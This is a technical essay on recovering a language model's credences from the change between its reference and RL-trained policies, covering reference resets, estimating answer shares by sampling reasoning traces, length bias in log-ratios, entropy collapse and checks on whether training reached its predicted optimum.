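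*DeepSeek-R1* replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, which divides R1-Zero's training into 26 rounds. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also resets the reference from time to time, because the penalty can otherwise dominate the loss and stall learning. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that with resets, a policy can keep improving until it reaches the best possible reward, if training solves each round accurately enough. Such a policy always gives the most likely answer, which makes its credences harder to recover.

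With a policy-first penalty, each round that converges multiplies an answer's probability by another factor of exp(p/β). After n rounds the total factor is exp(np/β), the same as for a single round with a penalty of β/n. Suppose β is 0.5, the credence in A is 0.6 and the original reference policy gives A half the time. The trained probability of A is then 59.9% after one round, 69.0% after two and 98.2% after ten. Someone who compared the trained policy with the original reference and used a β of 0.5 would recover a credence of 0.7 after two rounds, which is plausible but wrong, and 1.5 after ten, which is impossible.

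One way to correct for this is to compare the final policy with the original reference and use β/n. The other is to compare it with the last reference and use β, which requires a checkpoint from the middle of training but assumes only that the last round converged. The results can also legitimately differ, because the question classes change as the model learns to tell more questions apart. The original reference then gives an average of p(y) over all the rounds, while the last reference gives the most recent value.

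Resets may not be equivalent to a weaker penalty in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered the penalty to β/i in round i. Both methods would have the same best policy in each round if the earlier rounds had converged, but resets performed better. For R1-Zero, the β/n rule isn't correct even in theory, because GRPO's usual penalty doesn't multiply probabilities by exp(p/β).

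According to Hugging Face, TRL has an option, off by default, that replaces the reference every 512 steps with a blend of 60% of the current policy and 40% of the old reference. Blending doesn't multiply the probabilities, so β/n would not be exact for these runs either.

### What an outsider can obtain

R1-Zero is one of the better cases for an outsider. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined both R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it started from, so outsiders can measure each model's answer probabilities. DeepSeek also published the coefficient, the group size and the reset schedule. The main thing missing is the last reference policy. *DAPO* suggests that the R1 paper may have left out other important training details.

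R1 itself is harder to invert, because DeepSeek fine-tuned it on example responses between two stages of reinforcement learning. The second stage therefore started from an intermediate model, not DeepSeek-V3-Base. If we used the base model as π0, we would attribute the effects of that fine-tuning to the reward.

Open training code is more useful than open weights alone. *DAPO* uses no penalty, but its code and data are public, so an outsider could add one. A new run with a known β, a fixed reference policy and regular checkpoints would avoid most of the problems with published models, but the credences recovered would be those of the new model, not those of the published ones.

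For closed models, outsiders usually have neither the reference policy nor β. They can estimate the trained policy's answer probabilities by sampling, but they can't calculate log-ratios. They could still use labelled questions to check how often an answer that the model gives 95% of the time is correct, which requires no theory of how training worked. Without releasing weights, a developer could make the inversion possible by publishing both policies' answer probabilities on an agreed set of questions, along with the training rule and β.

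## Measuring answer probabilities when the model reasons first

Every version of the inverse requires π(y), the probability that a reply ends in the answer y. If a model replies with a single letter, its output scores give π(y) directly. A reasoning model first writes a trace, the text in which it works towards its answer. Many traces can lead to the same answer, so the output scores at the end of one trace are not enough to calculate π(y).

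### Three probabilities for one answer

Suppose a model has eight possible reasoning traces for a question. One has a probability of 0.3 and concludes B. The other seven have a probability of 0.1 each and conclude A. After a trace, the model almost always gives the answer that the trace reached.

| Quantity | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability, after a trace that concludes this answer | About 1 | About 1 |
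| Probability of the likeliest whole output with this answer | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Answer share, over all traces | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The π(y) in the formula is the answer share, because a correctness-only reward ignores how the model reached its answer. In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) write this share as the sum, over all traces, of each trace's probability times the probability of the answer given that trace. On mathematics and coding problems, they got better results by favouring answers with large shares than by favouring probable whole outputs. In this example, favouring probable whole outputs would favour B.

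As the model writes, the answer share gradually becomes the answer-token probability. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues tracked this change in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) by stopping traces at intermediate points and sampling new continuations from each point. In one trace, 12 was the most likely answer at first, but 18 later overtook it.

### Why the answer token looks certain

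By the end of a reasoning trace, the model usually puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 replies per question from three Qwen3 models for *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. Depending on the model and dataset, the answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of replies, whether or not the answer was right. GRPO training improved accuracy but left most of these probabilities near 1.

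Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that came from another question and reached a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in at least 92% of cases and was still almost certain of it. The answer token therefore mostly reflects the conclusion of the reasoning, not an independent assessment of it.

This makes a credence recovered from the answer token unreliable, because when the model's reasoning ends in A, the model answers B too rarely for the reward to affect B's probability.

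Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compared these measures in models that answer questions about images. They scored how well each measure ranks right answers above wrong ones, with 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. When a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters reasoned before answering visual mathematics questions, the score for its answer probabilities fell from 0.43 to 0.22. The score for agreement, meaning the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one, rose from 0.35 to 0.68, which favours the answer share. On identifying pet breeds, however, the score for agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.26.

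Asking the model to skip its reasoning doesn't give π(y) either. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the answer share, π(y), from the probability of the same answer without a reasoning trace. If the model reasoned during training, only the answer share determined the reward.

### Estimating answer shares by sampling

We can estimate an answer's share under each policy by sampling many replies to the question and calculating the fraction that end with that answer. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased and converges to the true share. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 replies per question from models before and after RLVR, grouped them by final answer and found that the answers became less varied.

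Suppose 1,000 replies from the reference policy contain 600 A's and 400 B's, and 1,000 from the trained policy contain 988 A's and 12 B's. Training used a policy-first penalty with β = 0.1. The logit of A is 0.405 for the reference policy and 4.411 for the trained one, so the two-answer inverse gives a credence in A of ½ + 0.05 × 4.005, or 0.700.

The standard error of a logit estimated from counts a and b is about √(1/a + 1/b). This is 0.065 for the reference policy, 0.290 for the trained policy, and 0.298 for the difference between their logits. Multiplying by 0.05 gives a standard error of 0.015 for the credence, and a 95% interval from about 0.67 to 0.73. Nearly all of the error comes from the trained policy having only 12 B's.

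A credence of 0.9 would be much harder to measure. The trained policy would give B about once in 4,500 replies, so 80% of samples of 1,000 replies would contain no B. With 95% confidence, an answer that never appears in N replies has a probability below about 3/N. This limit is 0.012 for the 256 replies that Kim and colleagues drew and 0.003 for 1,000 replies, so even 1,000 replies without a B would show only that the credence in A is at least 0.77.

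A common fix for zero counts is to add a small number to every count, but the result depends on the number chosen. Adding ½ would give a credence of 0.86, and adding 1 would give 0.825.

The table extends the example to a reference-first penalty. As before, β is 0.1, the rewards are undivided, and the reference policy answers A 60% of the time.

| Penalty | Credence in A | Expected B's in 1,000 trained replies | Standard error of the recovered credence |
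|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-first | 0.7 | 12 | 0.015 |
| Policy-first | 0.9 | 0.2 | Usually only a lower bound |
| Reference-first | 0.7 | 86 | 0.026 |
| Reference-first | 0.9 | 46 | 0.065 |

With a reference-first penalty, B is common enough to count in both cases, although that inverse's greater sensitivity to errors keeps the estimates imprecise.

Averaging the answer-token probabilities over the sampled traces gives about the same result as counting answers when nearly all of those probabilities are close to 0 or 1. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which proposed taking a majority vote over sampled traces, found that weighting the votes by probability gave very similar accuracy. For rare answers, averaging can be misleading. Suppose all 1,000 traces end in A and each gives B a one-in-a-million chance. The average would be one in a million,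 and the inverse would return an impossible credence of 1.17. B's real share comes mainly from rare traces that end in B, which the sample has missed.

Larger samples are possible but take a lot of compute. According to *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026), researchers have drawn up to 1,024 samples per problem to compare models before and after RLVR, and up to 10,000 in other work. At 5,000 tokens per reply, drawing 10,000 replies from each of the two policies would take 100 million tokens for one question. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that steers sampling towards rare outputs and then corrects for the steering,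 which can estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling can. A similar method could in principle search for traces that end in a rare answer.

### Wordings, temperature and length limits

One has to group equivalent answers before counting them and inverting the log-ratios to recover credences. Suppose the credences in two answers are 0.7 and 0.3, but the model writes the first as either "1/2" or "0.5". Both forms have the same log-ratio. Treating them as separate answers, and requiring all three credences to sum to 1, would give 0.467 for each form and 0.067 for the other answer. Adding the two forms afterwards gives 0.933 instead of 0.7.

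The best tool for grouping answers is the check that set the reward. Kim and colleagues trained one of their models with Math-Verify, a program that compares mathematical expressions, and Arzhantsev and colleagues used it to check test answers. If the training check accepted "1/2" but rejected "0.5", they should stay separate because they earned different rewards. Programs and proofs are harder to group, since the same solution can be written in many ways.

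The shares also depend on the sampling temperature. If the answers in the 1,000-reply example were single tokens with no trace before them, sampling at 0.6 would raise the recovered credence from 0.70 to 0.83. If training generated replies and calculated the penalty at the same temperature, the samples should use that temperature too.

Other sampling settings can remove rare answers entirely. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p. With a one-token answer and p at 0.95, an answer with a probability of 1.2% would never appear. During measurement, p should stay at 1 unless training also used a lower value.

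A limit on reply length cuts off some traces before they reach an answer. Kim and colleagues found that wrong replies were longer on average than correct ones, before and after training, so a short limit removes more wrong answers than right ones. If the limit removes the same fraction of B answers from both policies, the error cancels in the log-ratio. If it removes half of the reference policy's B answers and none of the trained policy's, the recovered credence in A falls by about 0.035 when β is 0.1. The limit used in training is the natural choice.

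### When traces carry evidence

Even perfectly measured shares can give the wrong credence, because the derivation of the inverse assumed that an answer has the same chance of being correct however the model reached it. That holds if traces differ only in wording. But an answer is usually more likely to be correct when the model calculated it carefully than when it guessed.

With a policy-first penalty on whole outputs, the best policy multiplies the probability of each output by exp(p/β), where p is now the chance that the answer is correct given the trace. Adding up the outputs that end in y shows that y's share grows by the average of these factors, again apart from Z. The inverse therefore returns

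β × ln(average of exp(p/β) over the reference policy's traces for y)

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) derives the same kind of expression for the value of a partial output, averaged over its possible continuations.

Suppose the reference policy reaches y by two equally common kinds of trace, one correct 90% of the time and the other 10%. With β at 0.1, the factors are exp(9) and exp(1), or 8,103 and 2.7. Their average is 4,053, and 0.1 × ln 4,053 is 0.83, but the average chance of being correct over the reference policy's traces is 0.5.

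The trained policy uses the better kind of trace in 99.97% of its replies that end in y, so those replies are right 90% of the time. The recovered number doesn't match the accuracy of either policy.

| β | Accuracy of y under the reference policy | Recovered number | Accuracy of y under the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
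| 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The recovered number always lies between the reference policy's accuracy on y and the trained policy's. It equals the trained policy's accuracy on y minus β times the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over traces given y. If β is small, the recovered number is close to the accuracy of the best traces, even if the reference policy rarely used them.

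These figures assume that we know Z. We earlier found Z by requiring the credences to sum to 1, but this also fails when traces carry evidence. A model that reasons correctly to the answer on 90% of parity questions may be right 90% of the time when it answers "even" and 90% of the time when it answers "odd". These two chances sum to 1.8 because each is conditional on different reasoning. If both answers had a share of 50% before and after training, the inverse would return 0.5 for each instead of 0.9.

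Z can be calculated directly from the log-ratio of replies that never reach an answer, because their chance of being correct is exactly 0. Suppose 20% of the reference policy's replies to the parity questions have no answer, and the rest are divided evenly between "even" and "odd". With β at 0.5, training would lower the 20% to 4.0% and raise each answer's share from 40% to 48%. The β × log-ratio is −0.81 for replies without an answer and 0.09 for each of the two answers. The difference, 0.90, is the chance that a reply with an answer is correct. This method works only if training gave replies without an answer a reward of 0 instead of leaving them out.

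### Scoring each trace separately

Inverting each trace before averaging avoids the trace-averaging error. This means sampling replies from the reference policy and calculating the probability of each whole reply under both policies. Multiplying the log-ratio by β and adding β × ln Z gives the chance that the reply is correct. In the example with two kinds of trace, this would give 0.9 for one kind and 0.1 for the other, and averaging over the reference policy's traces would give the correct value, 0.5.

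Scoring also removes the need to wait for the trained policy to produce a rare trace. The trained policy uses the worse kind of trace in about one in 3,000 replies that end in y, but half of the reference policy's traces for y are of that kind. However, the method requires the weights of both models, and each model must process every token of every sampled trace.

Small errors also add up over thousands of tokens. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the software that generates replies and the software that trains the model assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. In *LongCat-Next* (2026), the difference was around 0.001 for most tokens, but a single token could have a probability above 0.4 in one system and 0.01 in the other. Such a token shifts the log-ratio by 3.7 and, when β is 0.1, the recovered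 chance by 0.37. Scoring both policies with the same software removes this source of error, but not ordinary rounding errors.

### Why log-ratios grow with length

The log-ratio of a whole output is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. In traces that the trained policy writes, each token's log-ratio is positive on average, because the average is a KL divergence between the two policies' next-token probabilities. The sum therefore tends to rise as the trace gets longer.

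The best policy would keep this rise within the 1/β limit on differences in log-ratio. Real training can exceed the limit because it also changes phrasing and other habits unrelated to correctness. If the log-ratio averages 0.02 per token, a correct trace of 1,000 tokens has a log-ratio of 20 and a wrong one of 3,000 tokens has a log-ratio of 60. With β at 0.1, the inverse would give the wrong answer a probability of being correct that is 4 higher than the correct answer's, even though two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

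Whole-output log-ratios rank answers badly because wrong traces tend to be longer, a problem that *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also reports. Sampling from the reference policy reverses this length bias, because each token's log-ratio is then negative on average and longer traces look less likely to be correct. That may improve the ranking, but only because length happens to be related to correctness.

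The formula applies to a trace's total log-ratio, so the common remedy of dividing by the number of tokens doesn't work here. *Limite 1B* (2026) does this in a version of DPO, so that a difference in length doesn't look like a difference in quality. But if two traces have the same chance of being correct, their total log-ratios should be equal, say 5. Dividing by length gives 0.005 for a trace of 1,000 tokens and 0.0017 for one of 3,000, so the shorter trace would wrongly look more likely to be correct.

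## Checking whether training reached the predicted distribution

Accurate answer shares give the right credence only if training ended at the distribution the formula predicts. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on whether RLVR lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

The formula makes its clearest predictions about questions that have one fixed answer and that the model can tell apart from all other questions. If the penalty applies to whole responses, the success rate should rise on every such question. The correct responses should keep the same probabilities relative to one another, and so should the wrong ones. These predictions hold for both policy-first and reference-first penalties.

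### Success over many attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses to a question is correct, averaged over a set of questions. If the model answers a question correctly with probability s on each attempt, pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − s)^k. A success rate of 2% gives a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@128 of 92%, so a large k reveals correct answers that the model gives only rarely.

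If training raised the success rate on every question, pass@k would rise for every k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RLVR, and found that pass@k often falls when k is large. On mathematics benchmarks, the trained versions did better at small k, but the original models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at each problem in the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version. Tests on programming and visual reasoning gave similar results.

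The formula doesn't directly apply to those questions, because they were held out from training. But Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves and tracked its results on the training questions. Pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Some questions must therefore have become harder for the model, which can't happen at the optimum if the model can distinguish the questions.

Suppose the model can't tell apart the 100 parity questions from earlier, of which 60 have the answer A and 40 the answer B. With a policy-first penalty, β at 0.04 and a reference policy that gives each answer half the time, the best policy answers A 99.3% of the time on all 100 questions.

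| Attempts per question | Solved by the reference policy | Solved by the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 59.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 62.6% |
| 128 | 100% | 83.1% |

Yue and colleagues observed the same crossover. Here the inverse would return exactly 0.6, so a fall in pass@k alone doesn't show that training missed its optimum.

The sampling settings may also exaggerate the fall. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, which probably removes more of the unlikely tokens from the trained model because its distribution is more concentrated. To check whether a lower effective temperature explained the result, they also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy (a measure of how spread out its outputs are) matched the original's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's.

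Another comparison in the same paper is stronger evidence that training stopped before reaching the optimum. Yue and colleagues trained models with six algorithms and no KL penalty, and compared each one's pass@1 with the original model's pass@256. Without a penalty, an optimal policy that could tell the questions apart would correctly answer every question the original could ever solve, so its pass@1 would be at least as high as the original's pass@256. On held-out questions similar to the training ones, the trained models' pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 points lower. Adding a penalty with β at 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although a penalty should keep the policy closer to the original.

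### Replies from longer training runs

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that such runs are too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained models for much longer and report that these models beat the originals over a wide range of k, including on problems the originals never solved in any number of attempts. The gains depended on how long training lasted and how good the original model already was at the task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can extend what the original model can do.

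With β at 0.04, the formula predicts that the best policy would almost always solve a distinguishable question that the reference policy solves once in a million attempts. In practice, training may never sample a success that rare, and so never reward it.

If further training keeps changing what a model can solve, the checkpoint from a shorter run wasn't at its optimum. For the inversion, this holds whichever side of the dispute is right.

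Longer training doesn't reliably reach the optimum either. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from ProRL shrank after thousands of steps, and performance then stalled or began to get worse. *Scaling Up RL* reports that scores on a programming benchmark dropped suddenly when one run was simply extended. In other runs, scores levelled off while the KL divergence from the reference jumped. A policy that had settled at its optimum would show neither pattern.

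### Gains on easy and hard questions

A policy-first penalty with undivided rewards should raise the log-odds of success by 1/β on every distinguishable question, however hard it is. Stopping natural policy gradient early would also produce an equal rise across these questions. Kim and colleagues published figures that allow a rough check. They grouped training questions by how many of the original model's 256 responses were correct, and measured how much RLVR improved the success rate in each group. The table assumes that the average question was in the middle of its group.

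| Correct responses before training, out of 256 | Success rate before | Success rate after | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 17 to 64 | 15.8% | 40.5% | 1.3 |
| 65 to 128 | 37.7% | 74.3% | 1.6 |

The rise is about three times as large for the easiest group as for the hardest, so no single β fits. The two-answer formula for ordinary policy gradient stopped early fits better. It gives nearly the same value of ηt for the two easier groups, about 3.4 and 3.5, but for the hardest group it predicts a gain of less than 0.1 percentage points, and the actual gain was 0.6. The comparison is loose because the formula assumes two possible answers and these questions have many, but the pattern looks much more like training that stopped partway than like the exponential optimum.

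Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to how GRPO works. If all the sampled responses to a hard question are wrong, that question has no effect on the update. The model then learns only from easier questions, which can make correct answers to the hard one even rarer. Of the test questions that the original model answered correctly one to four times, 16.7% had no correct responses after training.

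Another experiment by Kim and colleagues tests whether training preserves the relative probabilities of correct responses. If it does, the trained model's correct responses to a question have the same distribution as the original model's, and fine-tuning on either set should have the same effect. Fine-tuning the original 1.5-billion-parameter model on its own correct responses raised its test accuracy from 62.6% to 63.4%, while fine-tuning it on the trained model's correct responses raised it to 74.2%.

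So RLVR had changed which correct responses the model wrote, as well as how often it was correct. This could happen even if optimisation succeeded, because a policy that can't tell questions apart should favour methods that work on more of them, and such methods may also be better to learn from. But the simplest version of the formula, which treats every question separately, didn't describe this model.

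A published checkpoint may not come from the end of a training run. Kim and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model for 225 steps and kept the checkpoint from step 150, where test accuracy peaked. That is a sensible way to choose a model, but it doesn't show whether the reward and the penalty had come into balance.

### Entropy collapse

The entropy of a distribution is −Σ π·ln π. It is 0.693 for two equally likely answers, 0.056 if one has probability 99%, and 0 if one is certain. Researchers usually calculate it for the next token and average it over many responses. A large fall in entropy during training is called entropy collapse.

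Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied it in 11 models from four families, with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. Performance R and entropy H closely followed

R = −a·e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each run. As H approaches 0, R approaches b − a, so the curve predicts a ceiling that the model reaches when it has no entropy left to lose.

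Without a penalty, the optimal policy has little or no entropy, but a policy can also lose its entropy before it finds the best answers. Once all its responses to a question are alike, GRPO has no learning signal, and training stops even though a better policy exists.

Other results suggest that the curve describes ordinary training runs but doesn't hold for every run. According to verl's *Recipe* page, the method that Cui and colleagues developed to slow entropy collapse beat GRPO by 6.4% on average with a 32-billion-parameter model. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used an adjustable entropy bonus to hold a 7-billion-parameter model's entropy near its starting level. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition kept improving and passed that of the same model trained without the bonus.

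Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how entropy collapses under GRPO in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. The entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and was soon close to zero. The result was almost the same whether they updated the model once or eight times per batch.

Xu and colleagues estimated how each token's update changed the entropy. Rewarding a token that was already likely lowers entropy by concentrating the distribution, while rewarding an unlikely one raises it. Penalising a token has the opposite effect. In the early steps, updates that lowered entropy far outweighed those that raised it.

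The formula predicts a much smaller fall than this. Suppose the reference policy gets a question right 20% of the time. Even with β close to 0, the best policy makes each correct response at most five times as likely, which adds ln 5, or 1.6, to its log probability. Over a response of 500 tokens, that is 0.003 per token. If correct and wrong responses were equally varied before training, the average entropy should fall from 0.25 to about 0.247. A policy that couldn't tell questions apart might narrow further by dropping unreliable methods, but it should keep all wordings that work equally well.

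Jin and colleagues also found that the average log probability per token rose for both correct and wrong responses, and that the gap between them narrowed. Both effects were larger in runs where entropy fell further. The formula doesn't predict the rise for wrong responses, since it implies that each wrong response to a distinguishable question becomes less probable.

Some of the narrowing is unrelated to correctness. GRPO's clipping limits how far an update can raise a token's probability (the upper limit) and how far it can reduce it (the lower limit). *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it even when the rewards are random. Jin and colleagues found that entropy also depended on the number of updates per batch and the variety of the training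 questions. The formula doesn't include the clipping limits or the number of updates, so the trained probabilities shouldn't depend on them if training reached the predicted distribution.

A flat entropy curve isn't evidence of convergence. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with one algorithm scored 71.0% on a standard mathematics test even though its entropy had fallen close to zero early in training. With another algorithm, the score of a model of the same size fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 because its replies grew until they hit the length limit without giving an answer.

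### When training ends below its starting point

A policy with a lower expected reward than its reference can't be at the optimum, since staying at the reference would have been better. Aphale and Liu (2026) describe what looks like such a case in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter coding model on example solutions for 1 to 5.8 passes, then trained each version for the same 400 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty.

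The version with the most fine-tuning had the highest success rate before GRPO, at 18.7%. In one run its success rate had fallen to 2.0% by step 200. Its best pass@10 during training was 0.481, averaged over three runs, compared with 0.806 for the version with the least fine-tuning. These figures are for held-out problems, so the reward on the training problems may not have fallen as far.

Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to groups with no variation in reward. If the model's success rate is p, all eight responses in a group earn the same reward with probability p^8 + (1 − p)^8. That probability is above 50% when p is below 8.3%, and it is 85% when p is 2%. Adding a KL penalty didn't fix the problem. A second coding model, whose success rate started above 35%, reached about the same pass@10 whichever version they started from.

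### Growing more certain of wrong answers

Most of these measurements concern tokens or whole responses, but computing the inverse requires the probabilities of final answers. Kim and colleagues found in their samples that final answers became less varied after RLVR. The entropy of the answers fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original model never or almost never got right. On those questions, the model's probability must have become concentrated on wrong answers.

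This is hard to reconcile with the formula if the model can tell the questions apart. Every wrong answer then has a 0 chance of being correct, so training should not change the ratios between the wrong answers' probabilities. Suppose the reference policy gives three wrong answers 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, and the trained policy gives them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. The first answer's log-ratio is then 1.79 higher than the others'. With β at 0.1, the inverse would assign the first answer a probability of being correct 0.18 higher than each of the others, although all three are certain to be wrong.

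The formula does allow such a change if the question class misleads the model. Suppose a standard method gives the right answer to 90% of the questions in a class, and the other 10% contain a catch that the model can't detect. The best policy will use the standard method on every question, and so become more certain of a wrong answer to the questions with a catch. The inverse would return 0.9 for that answer, which is a reasonable credence for a model that can't detect the catch.

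Falling answer entropy on hard questions could come from a mistaken but recoverable credence or be a side effect of other updates. Labelled questions can help distinguish the two. If the recovered credence in the favoured answer is 0.9 on many similar questions, and about 90% of those answers are right, the model was probably misled on the rest because they are exceptions among similar questions.

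*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports a related change in Qwen3-8B. During GRPO training, the model's average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence error, which is the ECE calculated only from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model also became almost equally confident in all its answers, as the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

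These figures show that calibration got worse, but they don't identify the cause, because the formula also predicts overconfidence. They can't serve as inputs to the inverse either, because the paper defines confidence as the product of the token probabilities in a response, not as the answer share. An average of 0.88 is surprisingly high for such a product. A 1,000-token response with a probability of 0.999 for each token would score only 0.37, so the measurement may cover only part of the response or include an adjustment for length.

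### When the model cannot represent the optimum

A model may also be unable to produce the predicted distribution, however long it trains. As β falls, the ideal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to correct outputs. Dymetman argues that this distribution is hard for a language model to represent, because the model would have to adjust its probabilities at every token to rule out incorrect responses while keeping the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. Giving nearly all the probability to one correct response is much easier, since the model only has to learn one sequence of tokens.

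When β is small, the objective can favor the easier solution of concentrating probability on one correct output. In one of Dymetman's examples, three of five outputs are correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and almost preserves the original ratios among the correct outputs. Another is right 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single output. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.44 for the first policy and 1.22 for the second. The second earns 0.05 more reward, so it scores higher on the objective whenever β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. If a model could represent only these two policies, training with β below that threshold would favor the one further from the ideal.

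Dymetman's three-token model, whose last token can depend only on the middle one, shows the same effect across a range of β.

| β | Probability of the most likely sequence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 0.04 |

The reference policy restricted to correct sequences has an entropy of about 2.0. With β at 0.2, nearly all the probability is on the three sequences that repeat one token, because this model can get those right by copying the previous token.

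Dymetman repeated the experiment with a model that could represent the ideal policy exactly, and it still collapsed when β was small, so limited capacity wasn't the only cause. Early in training, the model could raise its reward fastest by moving towards a single sequence, and it got stuck near that sequence. Starting the small-β training from a solution found with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. Someone training a model to recover its credences could therefore lower β in stages while keeping the original reference policy.

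### Which kinds of narrowing can be inverted

A trained policy can thus be narrower than its reference for three reasons, and they have different consequences for the inversion.

| Cause | What happens | Can it be inverted? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening that the formula predicts | Answers with a higher chance of being correct gain probability | Yes, with the right rule and β |
| Imperfect optimisation | Training stops early, runs out of varied rewards or drifts | Only if the path that training took is known |
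| Limited capacity | The model can't adjust some outputs without changing others | Usually not |

Stopping early is the easiest form of imperfect optimisation to correct for, because a different formula may still recover the credences from the partly trained policy, as with natural policy gradient. No comparable formula exists for a run that collapsed after the responses within each group stopped varying, because the final policy depends partly on which responses it happened to sample.

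Limited capacity does no harm if it only prevents the model from telling some questions apart. Those questions then form a class, and the inverse correctly returns the share of the class with each answer. But if the model can't set the probabilities of different outputs independently, the log-ratios reflect which outputs were easy to produce as well as which were likely to be correct.

### Comparing equally correct outputs

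Equally correct outputs should have equal log-ratios, and checking this doesn't require knowing β. Different wordings of the same short answer, such as "1/2" and "0.5", work well for this test if the grader used in training accepted both. Whole reasoning traces are less suitable, because two traces that reach the right answer on one question may not be equally reliable on others.

Multiplying the difference in log-ratio by β puts the error on the same scale as the credence. Suppose β is 0.04. If "1/2" has a log-ratio of 3 and "0.5" has a log-ratio of −2, the difference is 5 and the error is 0.2, which is too large for most purposes. If the difference is 0.2, the error is 0.008.

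*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) explains why this test often fails. Under ordinary policy gradient, an output's score changes in proportion to its current probability, so the more common of two equally good outputs becomes even more common relative to the other. Suppose two correct answers start at 20% and 10% and a wrong answer at 70%. When the total success rate reaches 99%, the ratio between the correct answers has grown from 2 to 1 to about 14 to 1. With β at 0.1, the inverse would convert this growth into a difference in credence of 0.2.

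Sinha and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy to move around a grid with four equally good regions. The policy ended up putting most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus. The researchers describe this kind of collapse as inevitable when training maximises expected reward. A KL penalty pulls the ratio of probabilities back towards its original value, but it can prevent collapse only if it is strong enough compared with the reward.

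### Repeating and varying the run

A policy-first objective with undivided rewards has only one best distribution over answers. Runs with the same questions, reference policy and β should therefore end with the same log-ratios, whatever random seed they use. If three runs give credences of 0.58, 0.60 and 0.61, random variation in training isn't a serious problem, but if they give 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, at least two of those credences are wrong.

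Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. The drift that Sinha and colleagues describe favours whichever output was more common at the start, so every run could make the same mistake. It is more informative to change something that shouldn't affect the result:

- **Train for longer.** Doubling the number of steps shouldn't change the log-ratios.
- **Change the clipping limits or the number of updates per batch.** Neither affects the predicted optimum.
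- **Start from a different policy.** With the reference policy kept the same, training should end in the same place.
- **Change β.** Under a policy-first penalty with undivided rewards, halving β should double every difference in log-ratio.
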